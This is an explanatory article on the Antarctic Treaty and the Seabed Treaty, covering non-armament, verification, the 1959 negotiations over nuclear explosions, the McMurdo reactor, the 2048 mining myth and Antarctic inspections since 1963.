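# Keeping weapons out of Antarctica and off the seabed before they arrived

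## What it means to keep weapons out of a place before they arrive

The Antarctic Treaty and the Seabed Treaty are Cold War arms control agreements that banned weapons from two parts of the world before any state had based them there. The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve governments signed in Washington on December 1, 1959, bans military measures south of 60° south latitude. The Seabed Treaty, which opened for signature on February 11, 1971, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (chiefly chemical and biological ones) on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile belt off each coast. The United States and the Soviet Union joined both treaties, which remain in force. Governments now face a comparable choice about whether to rule out some uses of AI before anyone depends on them.

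### Non-armament and other kinds of arms control

Non-armament is an agreement not to bring weapons into a place or use where none are yet deployed. Diplomats knew the idea by the late 1960s. According to *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, a US State Department account, President Richard Nixon argued in a message of March 18, 1969, that a seabed agreement would, like the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start."

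Disarmament, in the strict sense, means giving up weapons that a state already has. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an example. Each country had nine months from the convention's entry into force to destroy its biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, according to *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), a catalog from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The convention also bans these weapons everywhere, so a stockpile at home is as unlawful as one at an overseas base.

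Other agreements leave existing arsenals in place. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, and every other party promised not to acquire any. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) calls the treaty the cornerstone of the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

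A non-armament treaty lets states keep the weapons they already have. After 1972 the two superpowers could still build as many warheads as they liked, provided they kept them off the seabed. This makes such a treaty easy to sign, but its success is hard to judge, because a state may stay out of a place simply because it never wanted to go there. Compliance with a complete ban is easier to check than compliance with a numerical cap. To check a cap of 1,550 warheads, an inspector has to count them and worry about any that are hidden. Under a complete ban, finding one forbidden object is enough to show a violation, if it is clear which objects the ban forbids.

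Some treaties share features of both types. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 applies to particular environments (the atmosphere, outer space and under water), as a non-armament treaty would, but it ended an existing practice, since the nuclear powers had been exploding bombs in the atmosphere for years. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is closer to a non-armament treaty. It bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit and forbids military bases, weapons tests and military maneuvers on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

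Diplomats at the time treated these agreements as secondary to general disarmament, the larger project of reducing armed forces everywhere. *The United Nations and Disarmament 1945–1970*, a United Nations history, puts its chapters on outer space and the seabed in a part on "collateral measures of disarmament," separate from the part on general disarmament.

### Demilitarization, soldiers and dual-use equipment

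Demilitarization means keeping all military forces, bases and activity out of an area, whatever the weapons. This is much broader than a ban on nuclear weapons alone, and the superpowers argued over the difference when they discussed the seabed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the opening Soviet draft called for complete demilitarization beyond 12 miles from the coast, while the American draft covered only weapons of mass destruction, beyond three miles. The United States opposed complete demilitarization because it considered submarine systems and other technologies on or near the seabed vital to its defense.

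The American view of what to ban prevailed. Article I covers weapons of mass destruction and any structure or launcher "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons" (*Seabed Treaty Text*, 1971, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit). It does not cover conventional mines or microphones used to detect submarines.

Several governments did not want anyone to read that silence as permission, and the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* reproduces their declarations. Canada held that Article I does not give states the right to place other weapons on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, an area it wanted kept for peaceful purposes. India declared that other countries could not use its continental shelf for military purposes, and Mexico reserved the right to remove or destroy any military device it found on its shelf. West Germany answered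 in 1976 that such declarations could not give Canada or India more rights than international law already gave them. The declarations did not change the treaty's text, which does not demilitarize any part of the seabed.

Antarctica is much nearer to full demilitarization than the seabed. Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature," giving bases, fortifications, maneuvers and weapons tests as examples. The words "such as" and "inter alia" leave the list open, so a military measure that nobody had thought of in 1959 is still unlawful. The seabed ban, by contrast, covers only objects that match its description.

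Even so, soldiers may work in Antarctica. The second paragraph of Article I lets states send military staff and equipment there for research or any other peaceful purpose. A navy can run a supply ship to a research station, and an air force crew can fly in scientists, but the same crew would break the treaty if it went south to practice bombing runs. The presence of military staff at a station is therefore not evidence of a violation, and a station staffed entirely by civilians could still be in violation.

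The rule is harder to apply to dual-use equipment, which serves both civilian and military purposes. A satellite ground station is the usual example. An antenna that downloads weather images for climate researchers may also be able to handle data useful to a navy, and it looks the same in both cases. The treaty has no separate rule for such equipment, so other governments have to judge it by how its owner uses it, which is much harder to see than the equipment itself.

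### The Cold War setting

Both treaties date from a period when the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals and could agree on very little about how to check them. The Soviet government was secretive about its territory and treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, and Moscow refused. Talks on a complete nuclear test ban later stalled over how many on-site inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept, and the treaty of 1963 left out most underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Antarctica and the deep ocean floor were easier to negotiate over because inspections there would not expose either superpower's homeland. Each treaty also had more specific origins. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* recounts that scientists from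 twelve nations had worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month research program in 1957 and 1958, while seven of those nations claimed parts of the continent and some of the claims overlapped. According to NTI's *Seabed Treaty*, there was concern in the 1960s that advances in ocean technology would tempt states to build nuclear installations on the seabed.

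### How states check a treaty

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a breach, and a treaty can be strong on one and weak on the other. States can verify compliance by entering a site, watching it from outside, or relying on what the other side reports about itself.

On-site inspection is the most intrusive form of verification, because one country's inspectors enter another's facility, open doors and ask what the machines are for. Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives observers "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica." They may inspect every station and installation and the equipment inside, but ships and aircraft only where they load or unload cargo or people. The host has no right to refuse, and the treaty sets no yearly limit on visits. These are remarkable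 terms for the Soviet Union to have accepted in 1959.

A state can watch a site from outside, uninvited, using satellites, aircraft, ships or underwater sensors. A photograph can show that a structure exists and roughly how big it is, but seldom what is in it. The Seabed Treaty depends mainly on this method. Under Article III, any party may observe what other parties are doing on the seabed beyond the coastal zone, as long as it does not interfere with them. If the observer still has doubts, the two states consult. If the doubts persist, the observer must notify the other parties, and the states concerned cooperate on further checks "as may be agreed," which can include an inspection. A state with something to hide can therefore refuse an inspection. The exception is an object whose owner nobody can identify, which the state that found it may inspect after inviting countries in the region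 to take part. A party that remains unsatisfied can take the matter to the UN Security Council. The Antarctic Treaty also allows watching from outside, and states with inspection rights may fly over any part of the continent at any time.

Self-reporting is the least expensive way to verify compliance and, by itself, the least reliable, because a government that means to cheat can leave the incriminating item off its list. Antarctic Treaty parties must give one another advance notice of their expeditions, the stations their nationals occupy, and any military personnel or equipment they intend to bring in. These reports are more useful when inspectors can check them on site. An inspector can ask about a building that is missing from the list, and an undeclared military team is suspicious even if its work turns out to be harmless. The Seabed Treaty does not require reports, so an observer who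 finds an object on the ocean floor has no declaration to compare it with.

### The two treaties side by side

| | Antarctic Treaty | Seabed Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | Everything south of 60° south latitude, including ice shelves, with rights on the high seas preserved | The seabed, the ocean floor and the subsoil beyond a 12-mile coastal zone |
| What it bans | All military measures, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons, and facilities specifically designed to store, test or use them |
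| Who may check, and how | The 29 Consultative Parties, by entry on site and from the air; all parties must give advance notice of their activities | Any party, by observation without interference; inspection normally only by agreement |
| Duration | No end date; withdrawal only in connection with an amendment | No end date; withdrawal on three months' notice |
| Parties | 58, of which 29 have a vote | 94 states and Taiwan in SIPRI's list for January 2023 |

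Article XII of the Antarctic Treaty allows any Consultative Party to call for a review conference once the treaty has been in force for thirty years, a point reached in 1991. Descriptions of the treaty sometimes give it a thirty-year term, and NTI summarizes the article as a promise to keep the treaty in force for at least that long, but the article contains no such term. Leaving the treaty is slow. If a review conference approves an amendment that has not taken effect two years later, a party may give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect two years after that. A party other than a Consultative Party also drops out if it does not ratify an amendment within two years after the amendment takes effect. A state can leave the Seabed Treaty in three months if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests and explains what those events were.

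Sources disagree on how many parties the Seabed Treaty has. The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia are its depositaries, the governments that receive and record ratifications. The U.S. Department of State's *Status of the Seabed Disarmament Treaty* lists 76 parties, but it covers only deposits made in Washington, and its last entry dates from April 1996. The British list covers only deposits made in London. Belarus, Cuba and Ukraine appear on neither list, presumably because they deposited only in Moscow. SIPRI combines the depositaries' lists, so its total is the best available. That total includes Taiwan, whose ratification China calls null and void. The Dutch government's *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* page shows only 90 parties, partly because it omits Algeria and treats Guatemala as never having ratified, although Washington has a record of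 both. The Dutch page does include Croatia, which SIPRI leaves out. If Croatia is a party, the number of states is 95.

The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Parties* page lists 58 countries, made up of the twelve original signatories and 46 that joined later, most recently Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2024. Only 29 of them are Consultative Parties, which can vote on Antarctic decisions and send inspectors. All 29 attended the annual Consultative Meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. A country that joined later must do substantial scientific research in Antarctica to become a Consultative Party, and the last to succeed was Czechia in 2014. The existing Consultative Parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an applicant that has done the research. *The 2026 Deadlock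 Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes how this rule held up the latest applications, and how geopolitical alignment and trust between governments influenced the decision alongside the science. Until it gains consultative status, an applicant must open its stations to inspectors but cannot send its own.

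## The 1959 bargain that kept weapons out of Antarctica

Some governments had reasons to arm in Antarctica, which made the Antarctic Treaty a harder promise to make and keep. In the 1950s governments saw little immediate use for military bases there. But Britain, Argentina and Chile had already sent armed men to defend rival claims to the same land, the US Navy had practiced polar warfare on the continent, and officials in Washington worried about what the Soviet research stations might become in twenty years.

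### Armed rivalry before 1959

Britain, Argentina and Chile all claimed the Antarctic Peninsula, the arm of land that reaches toward South America, and the islands around it. During the Second World War, Britain also feared Japan might seize the nearby Falkland Islands, a British colony that Argentina claims. According to Historical RFA's *1943*, a British warship destroyed the coal and oil stores on Deception Island, off the peninsula, in 1941 to keep them from the Germans. Early in 1944, a party of fourteen set up a base there and replaced Argentine flags with the Union Flag.

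Argentina and Chile put up posts of their own. Hansard (1948), the record of debates in the British Parliament, mentions a series of British protests about posts from the summer of 1946–47. Argentina and Chile rejected the protests at the end of January 1948, and in February Britain sent the cruiser HMS *Nigeria* to the Falklands.

The most serious clash came on February 1, 1952, when a British survey ship landed civilians at Hope Bay, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, to reopen a base. An Argentine party already on shore forced them back onto the ship. The British government's statement in Hansard (1952) does not mention gunfire, but the University of Tasmania's collection of Antarctic documents lists a Falklands government report of shots fired over the landing party. The governor of the Falklands cabled London that the incident was presumably an act of war, according to History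 Today's *A Cold War*. Argentina said its commander had acted in error. The governor then went to Hope Bay in a frigate, and the British reopened the base.

A year later, on February 15, 1953, the British frigate HMS *Snipe* carried a magistrate and several police constables to Deception Island, where they arrested two Argentines and dismantled an Argentine hut and an empty Chilean one. The statement in Hansard (1953) describes Royal Marines as available if needed, while Royal Marines History's *Raid on Deception Island* reports thirteen marines ashore. By December 1953 Britain had six bases in the region and normally kept a frigate there each summer, according to a minister's statement in Hansard that month. The Chilean navy nevertheless had another hut up on Deception Island by March 1955, according to Hansard (1955).

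These were small fights over huts and flags, on land with no particular military value to anyone involved. A hut helped to support a legal claim, so each government had a reason to build its own and pull down its rivals'.

The American exercise was far larger and had less to do with Antarctica itself. Operation Highjump, in the southern summer of 1946–47, involved 13 ships, 23 aircraft and 4,700 men, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Operation Highjump*. The Navy feared a Soviet attack over the North Pole and wanted more practice in the cold, but the northern winter was coming on, so it moved the training south. The fleet included an aircraft carrier, two destroyers and a submarine, according to Ohio State University Libraries.

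The Navy also had orders, secret at the time, to do what it could to support an American land claim. Harris, in *Operation Highjump*, lists extending American sovereignty as an objective, along with finding out whether the United States could maintain permanent bases on the ice. The icebreakers did well, but the submarine was unsuited to those waters, and most of the aerial photographs were nearly useless for mapping because the expedition had too few ground reference points. Article I of the treaty now forbids such an exercise.

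### American fears about future bases

American officials did not think Antarctica mattered much to their country's defense. A May 1957 draft policy, sent to government planners with Boggs's *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* (1957), called the continent's strategic significance "remote." The draft also noted that the Soviet Union had built stations in the sector claimed by Australia and seemed likely to stay after the International Geophysical Year. It proposed that the United States respond with its own claim, tentatively on January 1, 1959. The National Security Council, the president's senior advisory body on defense and foreign affairs, adopted a version of this policy in June. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), the government would announce the claim once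 doing so no longer risked disturbing the Geophysical Year's research program.

That would have been a sharp break with past policy. According to Muntean's history of American policy, the United States had refused since the 1920s to recognize sovereignty over land that nobody could settle.

Within a year the administration had changed course. The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) for March 6 show Secretary of State John Foster Dulles arguing for a demilitarized continent under joint administration. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to shut the Soviet Union out and claim as much land as possible. Dulles had at first agreed with them but had come to think that nobody could remove the Soviets without force. He told the council that everyone agreed military use was unlikely in the near future, but that people had also seen little value in Alaska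 when the United States bought it, and that he was concerned about the next twenty years or more. President Eisenhower pointed out that if the Soviets set up a base and stayed, the United States could remove them only by force. Admiral Arleigh Burke, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, replied that he doubted bases in Antarctica were feasible at all.

The growing range of missiles added to the worry. The historian Ryan Musto (2018), in *Cold Calculations*, quotes a later interview with Herman Phleger, the lawyer who led the American delegation in 1959. Phleger said that missiles with a range of 2,500 miles, fired from Antarctica, could have reached the southern parts of Africa, South America and Australia, and that this had given the talks great urgency. He was looking back on a success and may have overstated the concern. However, an American government report from January 1959 had already warned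 that a Soviet presence less than 1,500 miles from South America could cause anxiety there.

Beck, in *Fifty years on*, says Antarctica had "negative strategic utility", meaning that governments had little wish to use it but wanted to deny it to the rival bloc. This fits the American documents well. The belief that states had no reason to arm is therefore about right for nuclear weapons and for the near term. It is wrong about the peninsula, where three governments were already using armed force on a small scale, and it leaves out the fear that a base built by one side would lead the other to build one.

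### Soldiers and territorial claims

In May 1958, Eisenhower invited the other eleven governments to a conference. He publicly presented the treaty as a way to continue the scientific cooperation of the Geophysical Year, which was due to end that December. His *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* does not mention missiles in its explanation of the treaty's aim. Diplomats from the twelve countries met in secret for more than a year before the formal conference opened in Washington on October 15, 1959.

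The Americans needed a ban on military activity that would not stop their own research program, which the US armed forces supplied. At a meeting in January 1958, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), Burke pointed out that an airfield built for civilian flights could easily serve military ones, and asked for a more careful definition of "demilitarization." General Clyde Eddleman proposed that Antarctica should not be used for purely military purposes, and suggested the word "non-militarization." Paul Daniels, the State Department's adviser on Antarctica, agreed that this was probably better and assured the officers that nobody meant to interfere with their current operations.

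Article I takes the same approach. It bans military measures in general but allows military personnel and equipment for peaceful work. Governments still argue about what counts as peaceful. But without the exception, the United States would have had to find civilians to do its navy's work, and the Joint Chiefs would have had one more reason to oppose the treaty.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty deals with the territorial claims made by seven states: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims and recognized none, but each maintained that it had rights in Antarctica. The negotiators left the dispute unresolved. By signing the treaty, a state neither gives up its own claim, or any basis it may have for a future one, nor recognizes anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing a state does can support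 or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

Article IV is as important for arms control as the military ban, because it removes the legal reward for occupying land. After 1961 a new Chilean hut on Deception Island could not strengthen Chile's claim, and Britain did not weaken its own by leaving the hut alone. Argentina, Britain and Chile still claim the same territory, and Article IV protects their positions only while the treaty lasts.

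### The argument over nuclear explosions

The delegates agreed from the beginning that Article I would rule out nuclear weapons tests. They disagreed about other nuclear explosions and settled that question last. Some American scientists thought nuclear explosives could dig canals and harbors, free underground gas or help study the Earth's crust. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission had set up Project Plowshare to develop these "peaceful nuclear explosions," along with devices that would release little or no radioactivity.

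On October 19 Argentina surprised the conference with a proposal to ban nuclear explosions of every kind. Phleger objected that the conference lacked the technical competence to decide the matter and that it belonged in the nuclear test ban talks then under way in Geneva. He also argued that a treaty meant to protect scientific freedom should not restrict a promising field of research. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also thought the question was beyond the conference. Argentina withdrew the proposal the next day, but its neighbors kept raising the subject.

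Musto used American, British, Australian, Argentine, Chilean and Indian archives to work out why, and found that the main fear was fallout. Australia's delegates said much of their weather came from Antarctica, so the wind would quickly carry radioactive dust over millions of people in the south of the country. Australia was letting Britain test nuclear weapons on Australian soil at the time, which weakened the argument. Rumors that Britain and the United States would test hydrogen bombs in Antarctica had alarmed South Americans in 1955. In 1958 the United States had set off nuclear explosions high above the South Atlantic, and Argentine officials said their public was still upset.

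Some of the pressure was political, since Argentina had local elections coming in March and opposition parties were ready to use the issue. The senior American diplomat in Buenos Aires suspected that the foreign ministry and armed forces had themselves stirred up the public alarm they now cited. Argentina's president had privately called an earlier American compromise perfectly satisfactory. Argentina also had a territorial worry, because the treaty would open the Argentine sector to everyone, and one Argentine ambassador said the government feared Soviet explosions there.

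On October 28 Argentina and Australia suggested a compromise that would allow peaceful explosions after notice and consultation. The United States accepted because the compromise would preserve the option of such explosions without giving any other country a veto. The Soviet Union refused. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, Phleger reported the Soviet argument that the exception would undermine Article I and make inspection harder. The argument was strong because nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test by technical means. The Soviet Union offered either a complete ban or no article on explosions. New Zealand ranked a complete ban first among four options and the compromise third.

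Grigory Tunkin, one of the Soviet delegates, could not understand why countries that were afraid of fallout would propose a procedure for allowing nuclear explosions. Argentina replied that it had expected the nuclear powers to reject a complete ban and had wanted to secure at least some restriction. With Soviet support, a ban looked possible. On November 10 the Argentine Congress passed a resolution against any nuclear explosion in Antarctica, and the next day Argentina's delegation returned to its original demand for a ban.

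The Soviet position then shifted twice within a week. On November 11 the delegation said it could accept explosions if every party with a vote consented. Phleger was angry at the idea of a Soviet veto but got Washington's permission to agree. On November 17 the Soviets stunned the other delegates into silence by proposing instead to make the ban subject to future international agreements on nuclear energy, an idea they had earlier dismissed. Two days later an Associated Press report, preserved in Papers Past's *Ban On Antarctic Military A-Tests*, suggested that the conference had settled on a ban with an exception for some scientific tests, but no such exception survived. On November 24 Phleger accepted a complete ban, "solely for the sake of obtaining a treaty," and after some final trouble over the wording all twelve delegations agreed on November 28.

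Article V therefore bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica, whatever their purpose, and the disposal of radioactive waste there. Its second paragraph contains the Soviet condition that if all the Consultative Parties join a wider agreement on nuclear energy, its rules also apply in Antarctica.

The United States had given up very little. Late in the conference, the State Department realized that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any special interest in Antarctic explosions, and that Article I would keep the Defense Department from carrying them out. The United States had spent several weeks defending an option that no American agency was asking for. Musto uses this history to dispute the geographer Paul Arthur Berkman's view that the two superpowers were cooperative leaders in making Antarctica nuclear-free. In Musto's account, the United States opposed the ban more than any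 other country, and gave way because it wanted a treaty and because its southern allies were siding with the Soviet Union.

The Americans also worried that the treaty would set a precedent. The Soviet Union and its allies had been proposing nuclear-free zones in Central Europe and the Balkans, which the United States rejected because NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces. Burke had warned in 1958 that the Soviets might suggest applying the Antarctic scheme to other parts of the world. The Defense Department said it could accept the treaty only if the ban set no precedent for outer space. By mid-November the State Department had concluded that a ban on an uninhabited continent would not affect nuclear weapons anywhere else.

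This caution had faded by June 1960, when Phleger told the Senate that the treaty was a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space. In 1962 American negotiators cited its nuclear rules as a possible model for outer space. Musto found in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) that later agreements took broad inspiration from Antarctica, but that regional differences limited how much they could copy. Washington had been willing to sign because Antarctica was isolated, which made the treaty hard to repeat in places with people and existing weapons.

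### The McMurdo reactor and other gaps in the nuclear ban

Article V does not forbid nuclear reactors, because they do not explode in normal use. The omission was deliberate. Phleger had mentioned a nuclear power station at the South Pole as one of the peaceful uses the treaty ought to protect. According to the head of the Argentine delegation, Tunkin privately sought support for a ban on all fissionable material, which would have included reactors, but the conference did not adopt one.

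From 1962 to 1972 the United States ran a small reactor at McMurdo Station, its base on the Ross Sea. The reactor, nicknamed "Nukey Poo," was meant to provide cheap power where fuel was expensive to supply. Its operators recorded 438 malfunctions, or about one every eight days. In 1972 a routine inspection found cracks. The United States decided to remove the reactor, partly because of the cost and the breakdowns and partly out of respect for Article V. It shipped the reactor home for burial in the southern summer of 1973–74.

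The Atomic Energy Commission found that the plant had slightly contaminated nearly 12,400 tons of soil. American crews removed it over several summers between 1975 and 1979, and most of it went to a burial site about 65 miles north of Los Angeles. The Navy's final report found no evidence of excessive radiation exposure, but some Navy veterans who worked near the plant have since reported higher rates of cancer and filed for compensation. The treaty allowed the reactor but prohibited leaving its waste in Antarctica, so a power source that was supposed to be cheap required a large removal job.

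The gap is still open. McGee and Shibata (2026), in *Beyond Article V*, note that the treaty also permits nuclear-powered ships and radioisotope generators, which make electricity from the heat of decaying material. The United States and the Soviet Union both placed such generators at unmanned Antarctic stations, and the last known ones were gone by 2015. In 2020 Russia planned to send the nuclear-powered cargo ship *Sevmorput* with building materials for its Vostok Station, but mechanical trouble ended the voyage early. McGee and Shibata found no public sign that Russia had submitted an environmental assessment. No government has announced plans for a new reactor in Antarctica, although smaller designs make one more likely. Because a complete ban is unlikely to win consensus, McGee and Shibata recommend that the Consultative Parties agree to presume that any such project needs a specific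 environmental assessment.

The sea is a much larger gap in military terms. Article VI preserves high-seas rights, so navies may sail south of 60° as they may on any other ocean, and a submarine carrying nuclear missiles can pass through without breaking the treaty. Argentina tried to narrow this gap in November 1959 by proposing to extend the ban on nuclear explosions to all waters south of 60°, but the United States persuaded the Argentines to withdraw the proposal.

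The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited its members from carrying out nuclear explosions at sea, but it did not restrict the movement of submarines. The naval powers gave up fixed bases on the Antarctic ice, which at least one American admiral thought were impractical anyway, but kept the freedom they valued most, which was to move weapons through the surrounding water.

### What the claimants and the superpowers gained

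The seven claimants kept their claims and no longer had to defend them with frigates and huts. They also gained protection against new claims from the superpowers, which might have been hard to resist. Beck quotes John Heap, a longtime British official on polar matters, who thought the parties gained little from the treaty but stood to lose a good deal without it. The nuclear ban made the arrangement easier to accept at home for Argentina and Chile, which had been reluctant to freeze their claims. Australia could do nothing about the Soviet stations in its sector, but it now had the right to inspect them.

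The United States avoided choosing between its allies. A large American claim would have overlapped with theirs, and siding with Britain against Argentina and Chile could have lost it votes in the United Nations. The treaty kept the whole continent open to American scientists, and inspection gave the United States a way to find out what the Soviets were doing there. One of Eisenhower's former advisers said that the Defense Department had approved the idea only because it expected a great propaganda gain. Some of the motives were less generous than those stated in the treaty's preamble. Daniels wanted to restrain Communist China in Antarctica while keeping it out of the treaty, and negotiating outside the United Nations excluded most of Asia and Africa from the decision.

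The Soviet Union kept its stations and got an equal vote and the right to go anywhere on the continent. Article IV also protected whatever basis for a claim the Soviets had from a Russian voyage of 1819–21. Only two years before the treaty, American planners had been discussing ways to divide Antarctica among the United States and its friends.

Soviet motives in the nuclear argument are less certain, because most of the evidence comes from Western diplomats who were trying to guess them. The British thought Moscow feared a disguised American weapons test. Phleger suspected that the Soviets either wanted no nuclear article or hoped to strengthen their position in the Geneva test ban talks. The timing also helped, because Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had visited the United States that September and relations were unusually good. They broke down the following May, after the Soviets shot down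 an American U-2 spy plane, so a conference held six months later might well have failed.

### Changing the treaty, leaving it and the 2048 myth

The Consultative Parties can amend the treaty at any time, but only by unanimous agreement, and an amendment takes effect only after all of them have ratified it. A review conference can approve an amendment by a majority of the parties present, as long as this includes a majority of the Consultative Parties there. But every Consultative Party must still ratify the amendment, so any one of them can block it.

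A blocked amendment also gives a state a way to leave the treaty. If a conference sent an amendment to governments in January 2030 and it had not taken effect by January 2032, any party could then give notice and leave in January 2034. A government that wanted to put weapons in Antarctica lawfully would need to find majority support for some amendment, see it fail, and wait at least four years while its rivals watched. This delay is useful, but it would not stop a government prepared to break the treaty.

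The treaty has no expiry date, but people have expected it to end for almost as long as it has existed. *The Times* of London reported on December 2, 1959, that it would run for thirty years, and Beck found the same mistake in later writing by Daniels and by an Australian diplomat who had taken part in the negotiations. In 1991 the parties issued a declaration celebrating the treaty, which stayed in force as before, but even Musto's archival study has a footnote stating that they extended a thirty-year term by another fifty years.

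The date most often given now is 2048, which comes from a different agreement, the Protocol on Environmental Protection. The parties adopted the Protocol in 1991, and it took effect in 1998. It bans mining and all other mineral activity except scientific research. Article 25 lets any Consultative Party request a review conference from 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect. An article from the World Economic Forum (2018) concluded that the parties could then drop the ban and start mining. Others have gone further and announced the end of the whole treaty.

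The mining ban has no end date either, as 360info explains, and a request for a review does not suspend it. Changing the ban at a review conference would take a majority that includes three-quarters of the states that were members in 1991, according to The Listener. The belief that the ban expires in 2048 was common enough for the Consultative Parties to warn against it in their 2023 Helsinki Declaration, as Daily Maverick reported. They also agreed on clearer wording for the treaty's website.

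The year 2048 does matter for mining because American negotiators insisted on a clause that provides a route to withdrawal from the Protocol from then on, according to Daily Maverick (2025). A state that withdrew would remain a party to the Antarctic Treaty and bound by its bans on military measures and nuclear explosions. A dispute over minerals could damage the cooperation those bans depend on, but neither agreement sets a date for them to end.

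## Inspections of Antarctic stations from 1963 to 2026

The Antarctic bans on military measures and nuclear explosions have no end date, but governments can rely on them only if they can find out what other countries are doing at remote stations. Under Article VII of the treaty, Consultative Parties may inspect one another's stations, and every party must give advance notice of what it sends to Antarctica. States have carried out inspections fairly regularly since 1963 but have been much worse at filing notifications.

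### How an inspection works

A Consultative Party first chooses its observers, who must be its own citizens, and sends their names to the other Consultative Parties. It does not have to tell anyone where they are going or when. The observers can then visit any station, and the person in charge has to let them in.

Under Article VIII, observers answer only to their own country's courts for what they do on an inspection. This matters because seven states claim territory in Antarctica. If a Russian observer broke a rule while inspecting a station in the sector that Australia claims, only Russia could prosecute, so an Australian official could not stop the inspection by arresting the observer.

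Ships are harder to inspect. According to the guidelines in *Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty*, observers need the captain's consent unless the ship flies the flag of a treaty party and is loading or unloading in Antarctica.

Australia has also used the right to inspect from the air, flying over two Russian stations, Molodezhnaya in 2010 and Leningradskaya in 2011, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. Leningradskaya had not operated year-round since 1991, and a flight is a cheap way to check that nobody has moved back into an empty base.

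In 1995 the Consultative Parties agreed on separate inspection checklists for working stations, ships, abandoned stations and waste dumps. Inspectors do not have to use them. The 1995 list for working stations has five items on firearms, explosives, military support and military equipment. It has fifteen on waste management and only one on communications, although civilian and military uses are hardest to tell apart in radio and satellite equipment. The emphasis on waste came with the environmental rules of the 1980s and 1990s, which added environmental compliance to the inspectors' work. The guidelines also call for inspectors to separate what they saw from what they read in documents.

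After an inspection, the observers write a report for the Consultative Parties. Under the 1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection, the inspected state can comment on the report before the next Consultative Meeting discusses it. The report then becomes public, but nobody has to act on it. The treaty has a small secretariat in Buenos Aires but, as NTI notes, no body to oversee how states carry out the treaty. Disputes go to negotiation, to arbitration or, if everyone involved agrees, to the International Court of Justice.

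Some governments would like more follow-up to inspections. The *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), by the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, summarizes the treaty parties' discussion of how inspections were working. Argentina argued that a recommendation in an inspection report is "only the opinion of a particular Party," and Spain and the United States agreed that it binds nobody. France and Britain suggested that inspected states report back after two or three years. Norway wanted to treat breaches of the treaty differently from recommendations, and thought a formal follow-up process could be useful for breaches. *Failing to learn from inspections*, a 2015 editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, describes Antarctica as "a self-policing continent," where each country applies its own laws to its own people.

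### Why Washington wanted national teams

The treaty does not provide for neutral inspectors or require countries to inspect together. In *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, former State Department official William Muntean writes that the United States insisted on this during the negotiations because of its trouble with multinational inspection in the Korean War. He does not specify which inspections, but he presumably means those by the teams from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia that monitored the 1953 armistice. The two Communist members could hold up investigations in the north, and the Americans came to regard the arrangement as useless.

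A joint team in Antarctica might have needed approval for its visits from the Consultative Parties, which decide by consensus, so the Soviet Union could have blocked them. A national team needs no approval, and its government can keep the destination secret.

The Americans also wanted experience with inspections, which they hoped to use in later agreements with the Soviet Union on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament. Phleger, their chief negotiator, told the Senate that Antarctica would provide "practical experience in the detailed processes of international inspection."

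To send a national team, a country needs a ship or aircraft and experts who can spare the time, and France mentioned both difficulties in the 2017 discussion. Countries may also inspect together, and many do, to share costs and language skills. Germany suggested a limit of three countries per team to keep the planning manageable. The United States did not want the Consultative Meeting to favor joint inspections over national ones. The Protocol also allows the meeting to appoint its own observers, but France pointed out that the meeting had never done so.

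### The first inspections, in 1963 and 1964

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at McMurdo and the South Pole, two stations belonging to its ally the United States. In 1964 the United States inspected several sites, including two Soviet ones. Its own stations had already been inspected, which made it harder for anyone to treat a visit as an accusation.

While planning the 1964 inspection trip, American officials wrote that surprise visits should not disrupt the harmony the treaty was meant to preserve. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the inspectors to remember that every country active in Antarctica had been "friendly and cooperative" toward the United States there. The United States then published the team's findings. CSIS points out that the Americans still arrived unannounced, so they did not think the treaty's words alone were enough.

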